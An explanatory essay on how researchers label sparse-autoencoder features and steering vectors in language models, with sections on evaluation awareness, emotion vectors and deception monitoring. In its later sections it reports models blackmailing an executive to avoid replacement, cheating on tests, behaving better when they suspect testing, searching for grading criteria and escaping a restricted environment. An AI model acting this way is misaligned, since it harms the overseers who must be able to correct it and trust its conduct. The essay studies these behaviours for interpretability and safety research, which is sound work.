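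These experiments are good evidence that some features direct attention, at least on the texts that activate them most, but they do not provide a complete label. "Makes heads in the next layer attend here" is a representational label for part of a mechanism, and someone would still have to work out what information the heads collect and how the model uses it. A feature can also have both roles. Features with clear token lists tended to affect attention less in most Gemma layers, but the groups overlapped heavily, and in Llama's early layers the features that recognised words could affect attention more.

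### "Dallas" and "say a capital"

In Lindsey and colleagues' diagrams of Claude 3.5 Haiku, most paths begin with input features and end with output features. Abstract features, which represent broader concepts or steps in a computation, usually come in between. In the Dallas example, "Dallas" labels input features, "Texas" labels abstract features, and "say a capital" and "say Austin" label output features.

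*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on methods, uses the prefix "say" for features that promote a particular token. In one example, a model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate features for saying each word's first letter in the right place, and these activate a "say DAG" feature. Without the prefix, a reader might expect that feature to be active on texts that already contain "DAG". As with a prefix in Apps Hungarian, readers can tell from "say" how they can use the name.

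The researchers wrote these labels by hand after looking at excerpts for each feature and the tokens it promoted. The 2026 blog post *How a failed experiment broke (and fixed) my view on feature labels* describes what they would have seen. A "Dallas" feature activates most strongly on the word "Dallas". A "say a capital" feature activates most strongly on the token before the name of a capital, which could be an uninformative word like "is".

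Activating texts can also suggest an output description if the labeller looks at the text that follows each activation. A feature that promotes the names of capital cities will tend to be active just before them, because the model is good at predicting text. But the same pattern would appear if the feature only detected that a capital was likely and had no effect on the prediction. Lindsey and colleagues' suppression test ruled that out for the "say a capital" group.

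Abstract features are harder to label. One example in the blog post is a feature for discussions of US states, which can be identified only by reading the text on both sides of the strongest activation. For another feature in the Dallas diagram, neither the excerpts nor the promoted tokens suggested any label. The post proposes measuring how similar the excerpts are to one another before and after the activating token, then sending the easy features to a cheap model and the hardest ones to a person. Its author had not yet tested this.

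### Labels from natural language autoencoders

In May 2026 Anthropic introduced a way to describe activations without collecting excerpts. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. The verbaliser turns an activation h into a written description, and the reconstructor R turns the description back into an activation. Training minimises

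‖h − R(description)‖²,

so it rewards descriptions from which the reconstructor can recover the original numbers. The trained pairs recover 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

This formula does not require a description to be true or even readable. The descriptions are readable mainly because the researchers first train both models on ordinary summaries of the text leading up to each activation, and then discourage large changes in style. The verbaliser also makes things up. For a text about a historical dynasty, it might mention a king who does not appear there. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such errors usually fit the text's general theme.

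The method describes whole activations, each of which combines many features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a post on the feature database Neuronpedia, Lin and Chanin (2026) instead gave the verbaliser the direction of a single SAE feature. Some of the resulting labels matched the texts that activate the feature. They called the experiment "super unscientific" and did not know why it sometimes worked.

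They also tried using the autoencoder to score existing labels. When they turned a label into an activation and compared it with the feature's direction, the score was almost always very low, even for labels that seemed reasonable. Comparing the label with the verbaliser's description worked better, but this measures whether two automatic labels agree, and both could be wrong.

*explaining sae features with foreign natural language* has the same limitation. Its author took 45 features from a Qwen model, translated their directions into the activation space of a larger Gemma model, and had Gemma's verbaliser describe them. On a similarity scale where identical texts score 1, the new descriptions scored about 0.16 higher against the Qwen verbaliser's description of the same feature than against its descriptions of the other features. The gap grew to 0.21 when the author mixed in an average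 Gemma activation. The translation evidently preserved some meaning but not all of it, since the new description of a feature for preparing food was about preparing mushrooms.

A label from a verbaliser also does not specify whether it describes the text so far or what the model will produce next, since the activation in a middle layer contains information about both. "Mushrooms" might mean that the feature responds to mushrooms or that it promotes the word, and a researcher would have to test both.

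### Forty features with scores near chance

*How a failed experiment broke (and fixed) my view on feature labels* tried to make better use of verbalisers. It gave the verbaliser whole activations, as in training, from the five texts that activated a feature most. A language model then summarised the verbaliser's five descriptions in one label. The experiment compared these labels with labels made from a shortened version of the descriptions and with standard labels, made from the five texts themselves.

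The author sampled 40 features from an SAE with about 262,000 features, trained on layer 41 of Gemma-3 27B. The labels were based on each feature's five most activating texts, and the tests used the next ten. On detection and fuzzing, all three kinds of label scored close to chance on average. In a third test, which compared numerical representations of the labels and the texts, about 40% of the labels were closer to texts that did not activate the feature than to texts that did.

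One feature suggests what may have happened. The three texts that activated it most were about selling designs on the website Redbubble, and the standard label mentioned Redbubble. The fourth text came from a honey shop, the seventh was a note about software fixes, and the eighth was an article about an Indian bandit. A label that fitted the first three was unlikely to predict the rest. The author concluded that the split between the top five texts and the next ten was inadequate. This agrees with EleutherAI's finding that labels based only on the strongest activations are too narrow.

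The small sample is a less serious problem for the main result. If scores had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across features, the average over 40 features would have a standard error of about 3 points. That is precise enough to show that the labels did badly on this test, but not to show which of the three methods was slightly better. The sample also doesn't show how labels would do in other layers, SAEs or models.

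The reason for the low scores is less certain. The features may have had no single pattern, like the incoherent ones in *DECODE*, or they may have had one that five texts were too few to reveal. Some may have been output features, since layer 41 is about two-thirds of the way through the model, and Arad and colleagues found input scores close to zero at that depth in Gemma-2. All three tests compared labels with activating texts, so a correct description of a feature's effect on output could have failed. The author did not include features with well-established labels, which would have shown whether the tests worked.

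*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a design that avoids several of these problems. Its labels come from up to ten of the most activating texts plus five from each quarter of the activation range, and the tests use separate articles that also cover the whole range. Some of the texts that should not activate the feature activate a similar one, so a label that is too broad will lose points. Two language models label the features, and each tests the other's labels. If labels scored near chance under these conditions, the choice of texts would be a much less likely explanation. But the tests still measure how well a label describes a feature's inputs, so the right label for the feature that promotes "she" and "her" could fail.

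## Features whose effects change with context or strength

An output description such as "promotes feminine pronouns" fits only a feature that does much the same thing whenever it is active. Researchers often check such a label by steering at a single strength, so they can miss effects that appear only at other strengths. Amplifying a feature labelled "AI self-disclaimer", for example, made one model give fewer disclaimers. A feature's effect can also depend on the prompt. A feature that helps a model copy words will promote "apple" after one prompt and "car" after another, so its label has to name the operation, copying, rather than a single concept.

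### A disclaimer feature at five strengths

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied how small chatbots answer open-ended questions about themselves. Qwen3-1.7B often replies that it has no personal thoughts or emotions. One SAE feature is strongly active on such replies, so they labelled it "AI self-disclaimer". They then steered with it by changing the residual stream at every token to

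h′ = h + c·d,

where d is the feature's direction, scaled to length 1, and c is the strength. A negative c suppresses the feature. The stream's average length at this layer was about 1,577, so a strength of 1,000 is a large change.

Steering experiments can be arranged in a grid, with strengths as columns and three conditions as rows: steering with one feature, with several features together, or with a random direction that distorts the stream by the same amount. The usual check of a label covers only one condition at one strength.

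For the disclaimer feature alone, they asked Qwen eight questions, such as "Are you sentient?", and collected 12 answers to each at every strength.

| Strength c | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Variety of words, compared with no steering | 0.58 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Intact answers | 29.2% | 89.6% | 92.7% | 12.5% | 0% |

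An answer counts as intact if its vocabulary is varied enough and it never repeats a sequence of five words.

At +500, Qwen often replaced the disclaimer with a contemplative voice, in phrases such as "I am deep in contemplation and introspection". Such introspective words rose from 0.62 to 15.2 per 100 words. On eight other introspective prompts, disclaimers were rarer to begin with, but they also fell, from 23% to 2%. Amplifying the feature should not have removed disclaimers if it simply produced them. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label describes how the feature behaves near its usual strength, but not elsewhere.

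The new voice was rarely coherent. Only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 were intact, and most of the others got stuck repeating phrases. A standard detector for broken text flagged none of the 96, because it checks only for very short answers and words or characters repeated many times in a row. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen added the measure of word variety to catch the repeated phrases. They acknowledge that the switch is only partly clean on Qwen.

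The original label may also have been poor. Given the four answers on which the feature was most active, Claude Opus 4.7 twice proposed a label about introspective reflection and never mentioned disclaimers. If that label is right, amplifying the feature should produce a contemplative voice. The label could also explain why disclaimers disappear at both extremes, if strong suppression stops the model from discussing itself and strong amplification makes it muse instead of disclaiming. The steered answers did add information, because they included contemplative recipes and engine explanations. From these, Claude produced the label "introspective philosophical contemplation framing applied indiscriminately to any topic".

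### The same test on Gemma

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found a similar feature in Gemma-2 2B, which they labelled as self-disclaimer plus comparison with humans. They used three introspective prompts and collected 36 answers at each strength.

| Strength c | −400 | −200 | 0 | +200 | +400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 2.8% | 61.1% | 97.2% | 97.2% | 55.6% |
| Answers in a "we" voice | 100% | 100% | 5.6% | 0% | 0% |
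| Variety of words, compared with no steering | 0.36 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.51 |

At a steering strength of −200, Gemma spoke as "we" in every answer, and 88.9% of the answers were intact. The disclaimer remained in 61.1% of them, so the two forms usually appeared together, although Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen treat this result as their clean demonstration that one direction has two coherent forms. Someone reading the label would expect suppression to reduce disclaimers but would not expect the "we", so the Gemma result shows that the label was incomplete. The result that contradicts a label comes from Qwen, where amplification removed disclaimers but most of the text was broken.

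Two other Qwen features show why coherence matters. The researchers measured the share of answers containing words such as "consciousness" or "reality". For a feature labelled "humans creating art", the share rose from 0% at a steering strength of −1,000 to 50.0% without steering and 98.6% at +500, then fell slightly to 91.7% at +1,000. For a feature labelled "metaphysical questions", the share fell from 48.6% without steering to 1.4% at +1,000. Although this drop resembles the fall in disclaimers, 88.9% of the answers at +1,000 were loops or nonsense.

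Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen don't estimate how common such switches are. They fixed a rule in advance and applied it to the 50 Qwen features most associated with introspective answers. The rule flagged one feature, which produced loose words separated by commas when steered, and missed the disclaimer feature. One of the rule's criteria rejected text to which the unsteered model assigned low probability. This criterion excludes real changes of voice and lets repetitive text through.

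Other studies also suggest that labels should specify a strength. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) found that some features had no influence until the steering coefficient reached 10 or more, and that steering with a tennis feature could produce text about other sports. On the input side, *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) found that different concepts often occupy different parts of a single neuron's activation range, so saying only that a neuron is "active" may be too coarse. Varying the strength is laborious, though. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of persona features, steered in both directions but did not examine how the effects depended on strength, because that would have made the outputs much harder to evaluate.

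### Three features together, and random directions

The other rows of the grid test for effects that appear only when features are combined. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen combined the disclaimer feature with two others, labelled "philosophy of mind" and "wonder/cosmos". Qwen could still write a recipe for tomato soup when they suppressed any one of the three at −500, but when they suppressed all three, it sometimes kept the layout of a recipe and filled it with invented codes, as in "Primary Ingredient: Tomato Vc. 100+".

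Any change of this size might have had the same effect, so they compared the result with 50 random directions. Three nearly perpendicular directions add up to a longer vector than one direction at the same strength, so they matched the three features at −500 with each random direction at −1,000. Both changes made the stream about one and a half times as long and turned it by a similar angle. The invented codes appeared in 7 of 72 answers with the three features suppressed. With random directions, the detector flagged only 6 of 2,400 answers, and most of those were false alarms, such as "fiscal year (FY)".

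On Qwen, random directions caused loops and similar failures in 8.5% of answers, compared with 4.2% for the three features. Five other sets of three features, chosen because they were active on ordinary instructions, never produced the codes but caused such failures in 8.3% to 54.2% of answers. The three features therefore differed from the control more in the kind of damage than in the amount. On Gemma the amount differed too, since amplifying three features together broke 58.3% of answers to unrelated prompts, while random changes of the same size broke 1.7%.

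Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen infer that the three Qwen features are jointly necessary for "grounded composition", meaning fluent text with sensible content. The name is broad for a pattern seen in seven answers, four of them recipes. On Llama-3.1 8B, suppressing one feature at a matched size did about as much damage as suppressing three, so the combination may have mattered in that model only because the total change was larger. The control also concerns the invented codes, not the contemplative voice.

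### Removing one feature in many contexts

In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) varied the prompt instead of the strength. They call a feature value-like if it is tied to fixed information, and pointer-like if it supports an operation on whatever the prompt supplies. A value-like feature might, for example, be tied to Paris whether the prompt is about capitals or holidays.

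They used Gemma-2 2B with three kinds of SAE, each with about 65,000 features, after the model's twelfth layer. For each prompt on which a feature was active, they did the following:

1. They replaced the model's activation with the SAE's rewritten version and recorded the logits.
2. They removed the feature from the SAE's list, rewrote the activation without it and recorded the logits again.
3. They subtracted the first set of logits from the second.

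In symbols, the effect of removing feature j is

Δ = logits(D(z without z_j)) − logits(D(z)),

where z is the SAE's feature list and D its decoder. Because both runs use the SAE's version, its copying errors don't count as effects of the feature.

Removing a feature always changes the activation along the same direction. Later layers then process this change together with the rest of the prompt, so the logits can change differently each time. To measure how much the effects agree, Hoang and colleagues scale each Δ to length 1, giving v₁ to v_n for n prompts, and average the similarity of all pairs:

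agreement = (1/(n(n − 1))) Σ v_i·v_k, summed over i ≠ k.

Suppose the vocabulary had only "apple", "car" and "France". Removing a copying feature might change the logits by (−2, 0, 0) in a prompt where the answer is "apple" and by (0, −3, 0) where it is "car". These changes are at right angles, so their agreement is 0. Removing a simple France feature might change the logits by (0, 0, −2) in one prompt and (0, 0, −1) in another. These changes point in the same direction, so their agreement is 1. Hoang and colleagues required an agreement of at least 0.8 before saying that a feature's effects share one direction. Since the scaling discards the size of each effect, a feature can pass this test even if its effect is much stronger in some prompts than in others.

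### Five tasks and the features they select

The researchers used five tasks to look for the two kinds of feature. The last three columns give the number of features they selected from each SAE.

| Task | Role | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal sequence copying | Pointer-like | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Word content | Pointer-like | 25 | 9 | 14 |
| PrOntoQA | Pointer-like | 78 | 22 | 20 |
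| Token translation | Mixed | 27 | 14 | 16 |
| RAVEL, countries of cities | Value-like | 12,900 | 2,828 | 3,654 |

In literal sequence copying, the prompt contains random words such as "attorney impair georgia all berry", followed by "enlarged". When the first five words appear again, the model must answer "enlarged". Induction heads perform this operation. In word content, the prompt pairs trigger words with a label, for example "produce" and "smell" with "find", and the model must spot the triggers among other words. PrOntoQA uses invented terms. After examples stating that every storpist is a stopin, the model must complete the same rule for a new character. Translation depends on both the prompt, which sets the task, and the model's existing knowledge, such as that "apple" is "Apfel" in German. In RAVEL, the model must supply facts such as which country Paris is in.

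For the first four tasks, the researchers selected features that were active just before the answer in at least 90% of the examples and across nearly all prompt templates. For RAVEL, they searched for a small set of features that can change the model's answer from France to Japan without changing other facts about the city, such as its language. The groups are hard to compare because the selection methods are so different. A feature that is active before nearly every answer might respond to the prompt's format and take no part in the copying. The ReLU selection for RAVEL contains about a fifth of the dictionary, so many of its features probably have little to do with countries.

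Ablation provides some evidence that the pointer-like sets matter. Removing nine TopK features together reduced accuracy on word content from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine similarly active features left it at 93.6% on average. For copying, removing five TopK features reduced accuracy to 65.1%, but removing five ReLU features reduced it only to 95.7%. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) likewise found that a token's feature could be important in one family of SAEs and redundant in another, even for the same model. The word-content and copying tests removed whole sets, so they don't establish what any single feature does.

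### How rarely effects share one direction

Hoang and colleagues classified each feature's effects as one of several shapes. The totals below combine the three SAEs. Features selected in several tasks count once per task. The RAVEL column excludes 8,750 features with too little evidence.

| Shape of the effects | Four in-context tasks | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|
| One shared direction | 3 (1.3%) | 25 (0.2%) |
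| Mostly within a few dimensions | 3 (1.3%) | 2,032 (19.1%) |
| Two opposite directions, or several separate ones | 0 | 26 (0.2%) |
| Diffuse | 74 (31.0%) | 2,589 (24.4%) |
| No shape that fits the tests | 159 (66.5%) | 5,960 (56.1%) |
| Total | 239 | 10,632 |

Effects rarely shared one direction in either group, and did so no more often among the value-like features. But the effects of value-like features stayed within a few dimensions much more often. Hoang and colleagues suggest that removing a France feature might promote "Japan" in one sentence and shift the model towards "Spanish" in another, depending on what fits the sentence. So even a correct label such as "France" is a poor guide to exactly which tokens will change.

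The researchers describe pointer-like effects as overwhelmingly diffuse, which is true of 74 of the 80 features that received a shape. They caution against extending the claim to the two-thirds of features that received no shape. The results also come from one layer of one small model, with at most 64 prompts per feature.

### Labels that name an operation

A feature that helps the model copy the word that followed a sequence last time may activate on texts with no topic in common, since the task uses random words. It promotes "enlarged" in one prompt and a different word in the next, so averaging the promoted tokens over prompts would produce a list with no theme. Labeling the feature "enlarged", or any other word from the answers, would be wrong. The relation between the prompt and the answer stays the same, so a useful label has to state that relation, for example "copies the word that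 followed the same sequence earlier".

Diffuse effects alone do not justify an operation label, because a feature with no particular job could also produce them. If the feature's operation is copying, removing it should lower the logit of "apple" where "apple" is the word to copy, and of "car" where "car" is the word to copy. The full set of logit changes would differ between contexts, but the correct answer's logit would consistently fall. Removing the feature should also impair unrelated operations less than it impairs copying.

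Some SAE features already have names of this kind. In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) broke function vectors in Gemma-1 2B down into SAE features and found what they call task-execution features. One of these, an antonym feature, is active on "and" in "hot and cold", just before the antonym. When used for steering, most of these features improved the model's predictions on exactly one task. Several translation tasks shared a general translation feature, so a separate feature had to specify the language.

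The label "antonym" needs a verb, as in "gives the antonym", even if "antonym" is a concept like any other. "Say Austin" needs a verb for the same reason, but for the antonym feature, the word to say depends on the prompt.

Hoang and colleagues suggest that fixed steering vectors may be insufficient for controlling operations such as copying. These steering results also qualify that suggestion, because the antonym feature has one fixed direction in the residual stream but promotes different answers for different words. A fixed direction earlier in the model can therefore have effects on the logits that vary with the input.

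### Pointers in programs and in models

Simonyi's constructors also name things whose contents vary, since a px can point to any x. The constructor mp, for maps, resembles the word-content and translation tasks more closely. A translation feature might be equivalent to a map from English words to German ones, and its name would specify the kinds of input and output without listing any words.

Names for procedures are closer still. Simonyi found that a type tag with a qualifier did not work well for procedures, so he made separate rules for them. A procedure's name starts with the type of any value it returns, as in XwFromXl, followed by one or two words for the action, usually a transitive verb. In OpenFn, Open is the action and fn is the type of the argument. "Gives the antonym" follows a similar pattern.

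Hoang and colleagues' term "pointer-like" is a semantic label, because it describes a feature's role in a task. It sounds representational because a pointer in a program holds a memory address, but their measurements don't show that a pointer-like feature contains a location or that the model uses it to look anything up.

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) use "pointer" for an actual mechanism. They gave Llama-3 70B short stories in which two characters fill containers with different drinks, and asked what one character believed a container held. They proposed that the model first forms a pointer that identifies the right drink by its order in the story, and later uses attention to retrieve the drink itself.

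To test this, researchers took activations from the end of one prompt and inserted them into another. The prompt that received them told a story in which beer came first and coffee second, and the correct answer was coffee. The activations came from a story in which tea came first and was the correct answer. If they held the answer itself, the model should switch to tea. If they held a pointer to the first drink, the model should answer beer, which is wrong for the receiving story and does not occur in the other one. The model answered beer with activations from layers 34 to 52, and tea with activations from after layer 56. This is good evidence that the model holds a pointer in the earlier layers and the drink in the later ones.

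As with induction, one operation can have several mechanisms. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) studied how models retrieve an item that the prompt has paired with another. One mechanism relies on position and becomes unreliable for items in the middle. For those items, two other mechanisms, called lexical and reflexive, contribute more. The label "retrieves the paired item" could therefore be correct for every item, while "follows a pointer to a position" would be accurate only for some.

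## Words for mental states as feature labels

A label such as "copies the word that followed" describes what a feature does with text. In safety assessments, AI developers also use words for mental states, such as "deception", "desperate" or "guilt". These words are ambiguous, so a "deception" feature might respond to stories about liars, make the model write about lying, or be active when the model itself deceives someone. The third possibility matters most for safety and needs the most evidence. The AI researcher Drew McDermott described a similar problem in 1976 and proposed testing an argument by replacing the word with a meaningless symbol and seeing how much of the argument remains.

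### A loop called UNDERSTAND

McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, objected to programs whose parts had names like UNDERSTAND and GOAL. A researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what the program was supposed to demonstrate, and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 and seeing whether anyone still believed it carried out some part of understanding. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes this passage and applies McDermott's term for such names, "wishful mnemonics", to modern AI. The programmer Ireson-Paine explains wishful mnemonics as names that describe what the programmer would like the program to do instead of what it does.

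McDermott also applied the test to semantic networks, in which a program stores facts as links between named nodes. The entry IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND) looks like knowledge about happiness. If the programmer renames the second node G1073, the entry becomes IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), which McDermott thought looked much more dubious. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Truly Part of You* replaces every name, leaving G1071(G1072, G1073). A reader could no longer tell that the entry was about happiness, or recover the original names from what is left.

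Simonyi also advised against using common English words as tags, but he worried that programmers would confuse the ordinary word with the technical one, whereas McDermott worried that people would credit the program with an ability it lacked.

Researchers have more evidence for labeling an SAE feature than they had for the HAPPINESS node, which contained only its links. A feature has texts that activate it, tokens it promotes and effects that researchers can measure. If someone deletes the feature's label, another person can try to recover it from this evidence.

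### Deleting the labels

Suppose a researcher reports that "the deception feature" was active when a chatbot told a customer that a refund was impossible. If the report called it "feature 31,207" instead, the reader would have to ask what else activates it. The strongest examples might come from spy novels, news about fraud and advice on bluffing at poker. A second labeller might well choose "deception" again, but "text about deception" would fit equally well. The feature might have been active only because the customer had accused the shop of lying. To show that the feature detects lies by the chatbot, the researcher would need to find it active when the chatbot misleads someone, and inactive when the chatbot makes an honest mistake or discusses another person's lie.

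The original labels do not always recur. Claude twice proposed a label about introspection for the feature that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen had labelled "AI self-disclaimer".

A circuit diagram multiplies the problem because each label affects how people read the others. An imaginary diagram might show the following path:

"question from an auditor" → "awareness of being tested" → "concealment" → "I have no record of that"

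This looks like a motive followed by a lie. If numbers replace the labels, it becomes F1 → F2 → F3 → "I have no record of that". Researchers can still test the arrows, for example by checking whether suppressing F2 weakens F3. But the same features could also be labeled "formal question", "office paperwork" and "missing information", in which case the model may have no record. Researchers could test the two accounts by putting the record in the prompt. A feature for missing information should then become inactive, while a feature for concealment might not.

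The labels in the Dallas diagram do better on this test, because someone who saw only numbers would have had no reason to predict that swapping two groups of features would change "Austin" to "Sacramento".

### "Fake or suspicious content"

Claude Sonnet 4.5 often writes during safety tests that it is probably being tested, and models rarely do anything harmful after writing this. They might therefore behave worse in real use than in tests. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (September 2025) describes an attempt to find this "evaluation awareness" inside the model and measure its influence.

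The researchers trained an SAE on the model's middle layer and listed the features whose activity grew most between an early stage of post-training and the final model. A language model wrote most of the labels, and people rewrote some of them after looking at the texts that activated the features and the tokens the features promoted. The researchers singled out four features, all with rewritten labels: "Fake or suspicious content", "Fictional content and entities", "Machine-generated text" and "Rationalism and AI safety". The first activates strongly on false statements and invented terms, and promotes "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious".

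None of these labels mentions tests, so "evaluation awareness" is a further interpretation. Many of the scenarios were honeypots, which tempt the model to misbehave, for example by falsifying sales records. On one set of honeypots, the researchers measured activity only while the model read the prompt, so the features were not just responding to the model's own remarks about tests. But a story about falsified records is suspicious whether or not it is a test, and the features could have been responding to that.

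The same lists include features that do not fit the interpretation. On scenarios about financial crime, the feature whose activity grew most was labelled as sexual roleplay, and a feature for colons in structured data ranked in the top six on three sets of scenarios. It would be odd to infer from the first label that the model interpreted financial crime as sexual roleplay, and the labels that do fit the interpretation call for the same caution.

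The intervention, in which the researchers suppressed 14 directions one at a time, is better evidence. Ten were SAE features, including "Living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional". Without steering, the model mentioned being tested in over 80% of 100 honeypots and misbehaved in none. Suppressing any of the 14 directions significantly reduced these mentions, and suppressing some of them raised the rate of misbehaviour, to at most 8–9%. Suppressing ten random features of the same size reduced the mentions less and caused no misbehaviour. On a set about sabotaging research, misbehaviour rose from zero to a few percent, and on the financial scenarios it stayed at zero.

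Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depends partly on evaluation awareness. The results with random features make it unlikely that just any disturbance of that size would have the same effect, but the random features were matched in size only to the SAE features, not to the directions from pairs of prompts.

A more specific alternative was that the directions mixed evaluation awareness with ethics. The researchers thought this less likely because the prompts did not mention good or bad behaviour and the features' texts did not suggest ethical concepts. This argument relies partly on what the labels mean, which works well for "fictional" and "real" but less well for a feature that promotes "fraud". A model less alert to fraud might go along with it even if it still suspected a test.

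One transcript counts against that explanation. With the "Fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, the model trained a system on data marked "DO NOT USE" while stating that this violated the policy. It had noticed the problem and gone ahead, as one would expect if it had stopped treating the scenario as a test. But this is one example, and the features did not explain much of the model's ordinary behaviour. In 1,000 answers from an earlier version, their activity only weakly predicted misbehaviour.

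*Tim Hua's Shortform* reports a different result for the next large model, Claude Opus 4.5, where suppressing similar directions reduced mentions of tests but had little effect on misbehaviour. Hua guesses that different training had made the model rely less on the thought of being tested as a reminder to behave well. A commenter suggested that such steering might also suppress other traits, such as a willingness to say controversial things. The model could then stop mentioning tests while still being aware of them. "Reducing mentions of tests" is therefore a safer description of the experiment than "suppressing evaluation awareness".

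### "Desperate" and "calm"

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, began with words and looked for matching directions. They listed 171 words for emotions and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each, without using the word or its direct synonyms. They then averaged the model's activations over the stories and calculated

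v_e = average for emotion e − average over all emotions.

The researchers also removed the directions that varied most in emotionally neutral dialogues. The "desperate" vector distinguishes stories about desperate characters from the other stories. Its name is closer to a declared name than an SAE feature's name is, but whether the vector acts like desperation in other settings still has to be tested.

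Some of the checks did not depend on emotional words in the prompt. In a message from a user who had taken Tylenol for back pain, the researchers changed only the dose. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less so.

They then steered the model by 5% of the residual stream's average length in two situations. In the first, the model acted as a company's email assistant and was told that it was about to be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. This experiment used an early version of the model, because the final version recognised the test too often to attempt blackmail. In the second, the model had to write a function that added up a list faster than was possible without cheating, but it could cheat with a formula that happened to work for the lists in the tests.

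| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| More "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Less "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Adding and subtracting the same vector had opposite effects, which general damage to the model would not explain. The researchers had expected more blackmail with "desperate" and less with "calm", so here the words led to correct predictions.

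Other emotions had less predictable effects. "Happy" and "sad" both reduced blackmail. "Angry" increased it at low strength, but at high strength the model told the whole company about the affair, so it had nothing left to threaten with. Reducing "nervous" also increased blackmail, and Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a shorter account of the same work, suggests that the model had lost its hesitation. That is plausible, but if blackmail had fallen, the explanation could have been that a less nervous model had less reason to panic. Everyday psychology can explain either result afterwards, so such an explanation adds little support for the label.

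If we rename the "desperate" vector E44, a less psychological label also seems possible, such as "a situation with high stakes and little time". The tokens it promotes include "urgent" and "bankrupt" as well as "desperate", which might fit either label. Testing whether the vector activates on a story about a paramedic who stays composed in an emergency would help to separate the two.

Calling a person desperate also implies a lasting state of that person. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, whether it belongs to the model's character, the user or someone in an email. They found no evidence that the vectors track a lasting state of any one of them. For instance, the "desperate" vector became active when the executive begged a colleague to keep the affair secret. The researchers call what they found "functional emotions",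 meaning patterns of behaviour modelled on human emotions and driven by representations of emotion concepts. They explicitly do not claim that the model feels anything.

### Deception features that stayed inactive

*The Secret Agenda* (2025) tested whether features with automatic labels about deception were active when models lied in a game. The features came from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models. Four of them were inactive in most of the examples: "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts". Only "secrecy in interactions" was reliably active. The paper concludes that automatically labelled features fail to capture strategic dishonesty.

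The labels might still correctly describe the inputs that activate the features. There is no reason to expect a feature for misinformation in the news to respond to a lie in a game. The result shows that people cannot use these features as lie detectors, and that inactive "deception" features are poor evidence of honesty.

This also matters for the Sonnet 4.5 assessment, where Anthropic argued that the model was not strategically deceiving its testers. Anthropic noted that it had found no features related to deception or secrecy among those that changed during training, but called the experiments "far from airtight". The model and SAE differed from those in *The Secret Agenda*, so they may have had better deception features, but the argument still needs evidence that such features would have been active if the model had been deceptive.

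Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, describes a different use of such labels. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of that part of the card, an automated system monitored features for concepts such as deception, distress and reward hacking (getting a good score by cheating). The system sampled transcripts from training, flagged those in which such a feature's activity reached the 99th percentile, and filtered them for worrying behaviour. For example, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched a file system for its grading criteria.

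*White-Box Interpretability*, a companion summary, explains that Anthropic identified causally important features by gradient attribution. This method uses the model's gradients to estimate, without removing a feature, how much it affects the output. It could show that a feature labeled "manipulation" affected the output, but not that the label was accurate.

In this system, the label mainly helps people find transcripts. The model's search for grading criteria would be just as worrying if the feature had only a number, because the commands show what the model did. The words "strategic manipulation" imply an intention that the search alone does not establish.

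### How the words travel

Mitchell argues that such words can mislead the public and journalists, and can unconsciously affect how experts think about their own systems. She says this can happen even if experts use the words only as shorthand and know that a program does not understand or want things as people do.

The coverage of Sonnet 4.5 gives some support to her first point. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* names two of the feature labels and then says that the model "appeared to learn how to recognize when it was being set up". Anthropic's interpretation was instead that the model may have been able to recognise tests from near the start of post-training, and that this recognition became more prominent. The article also reports the steering results, so its case does not rest on the labels alone.

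The labels for Mythos Preview have also entered policy debate. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* mentions features for concealment and strategic manipulation in the same passage as the model's actions, such as escaping a restricted environment and publicising how it did so. The actions are strong evidence by themselves. Readers who have only the features' labels cannot tell how well anyone tested them, even though the features seem to reveal why the model acted as it did.

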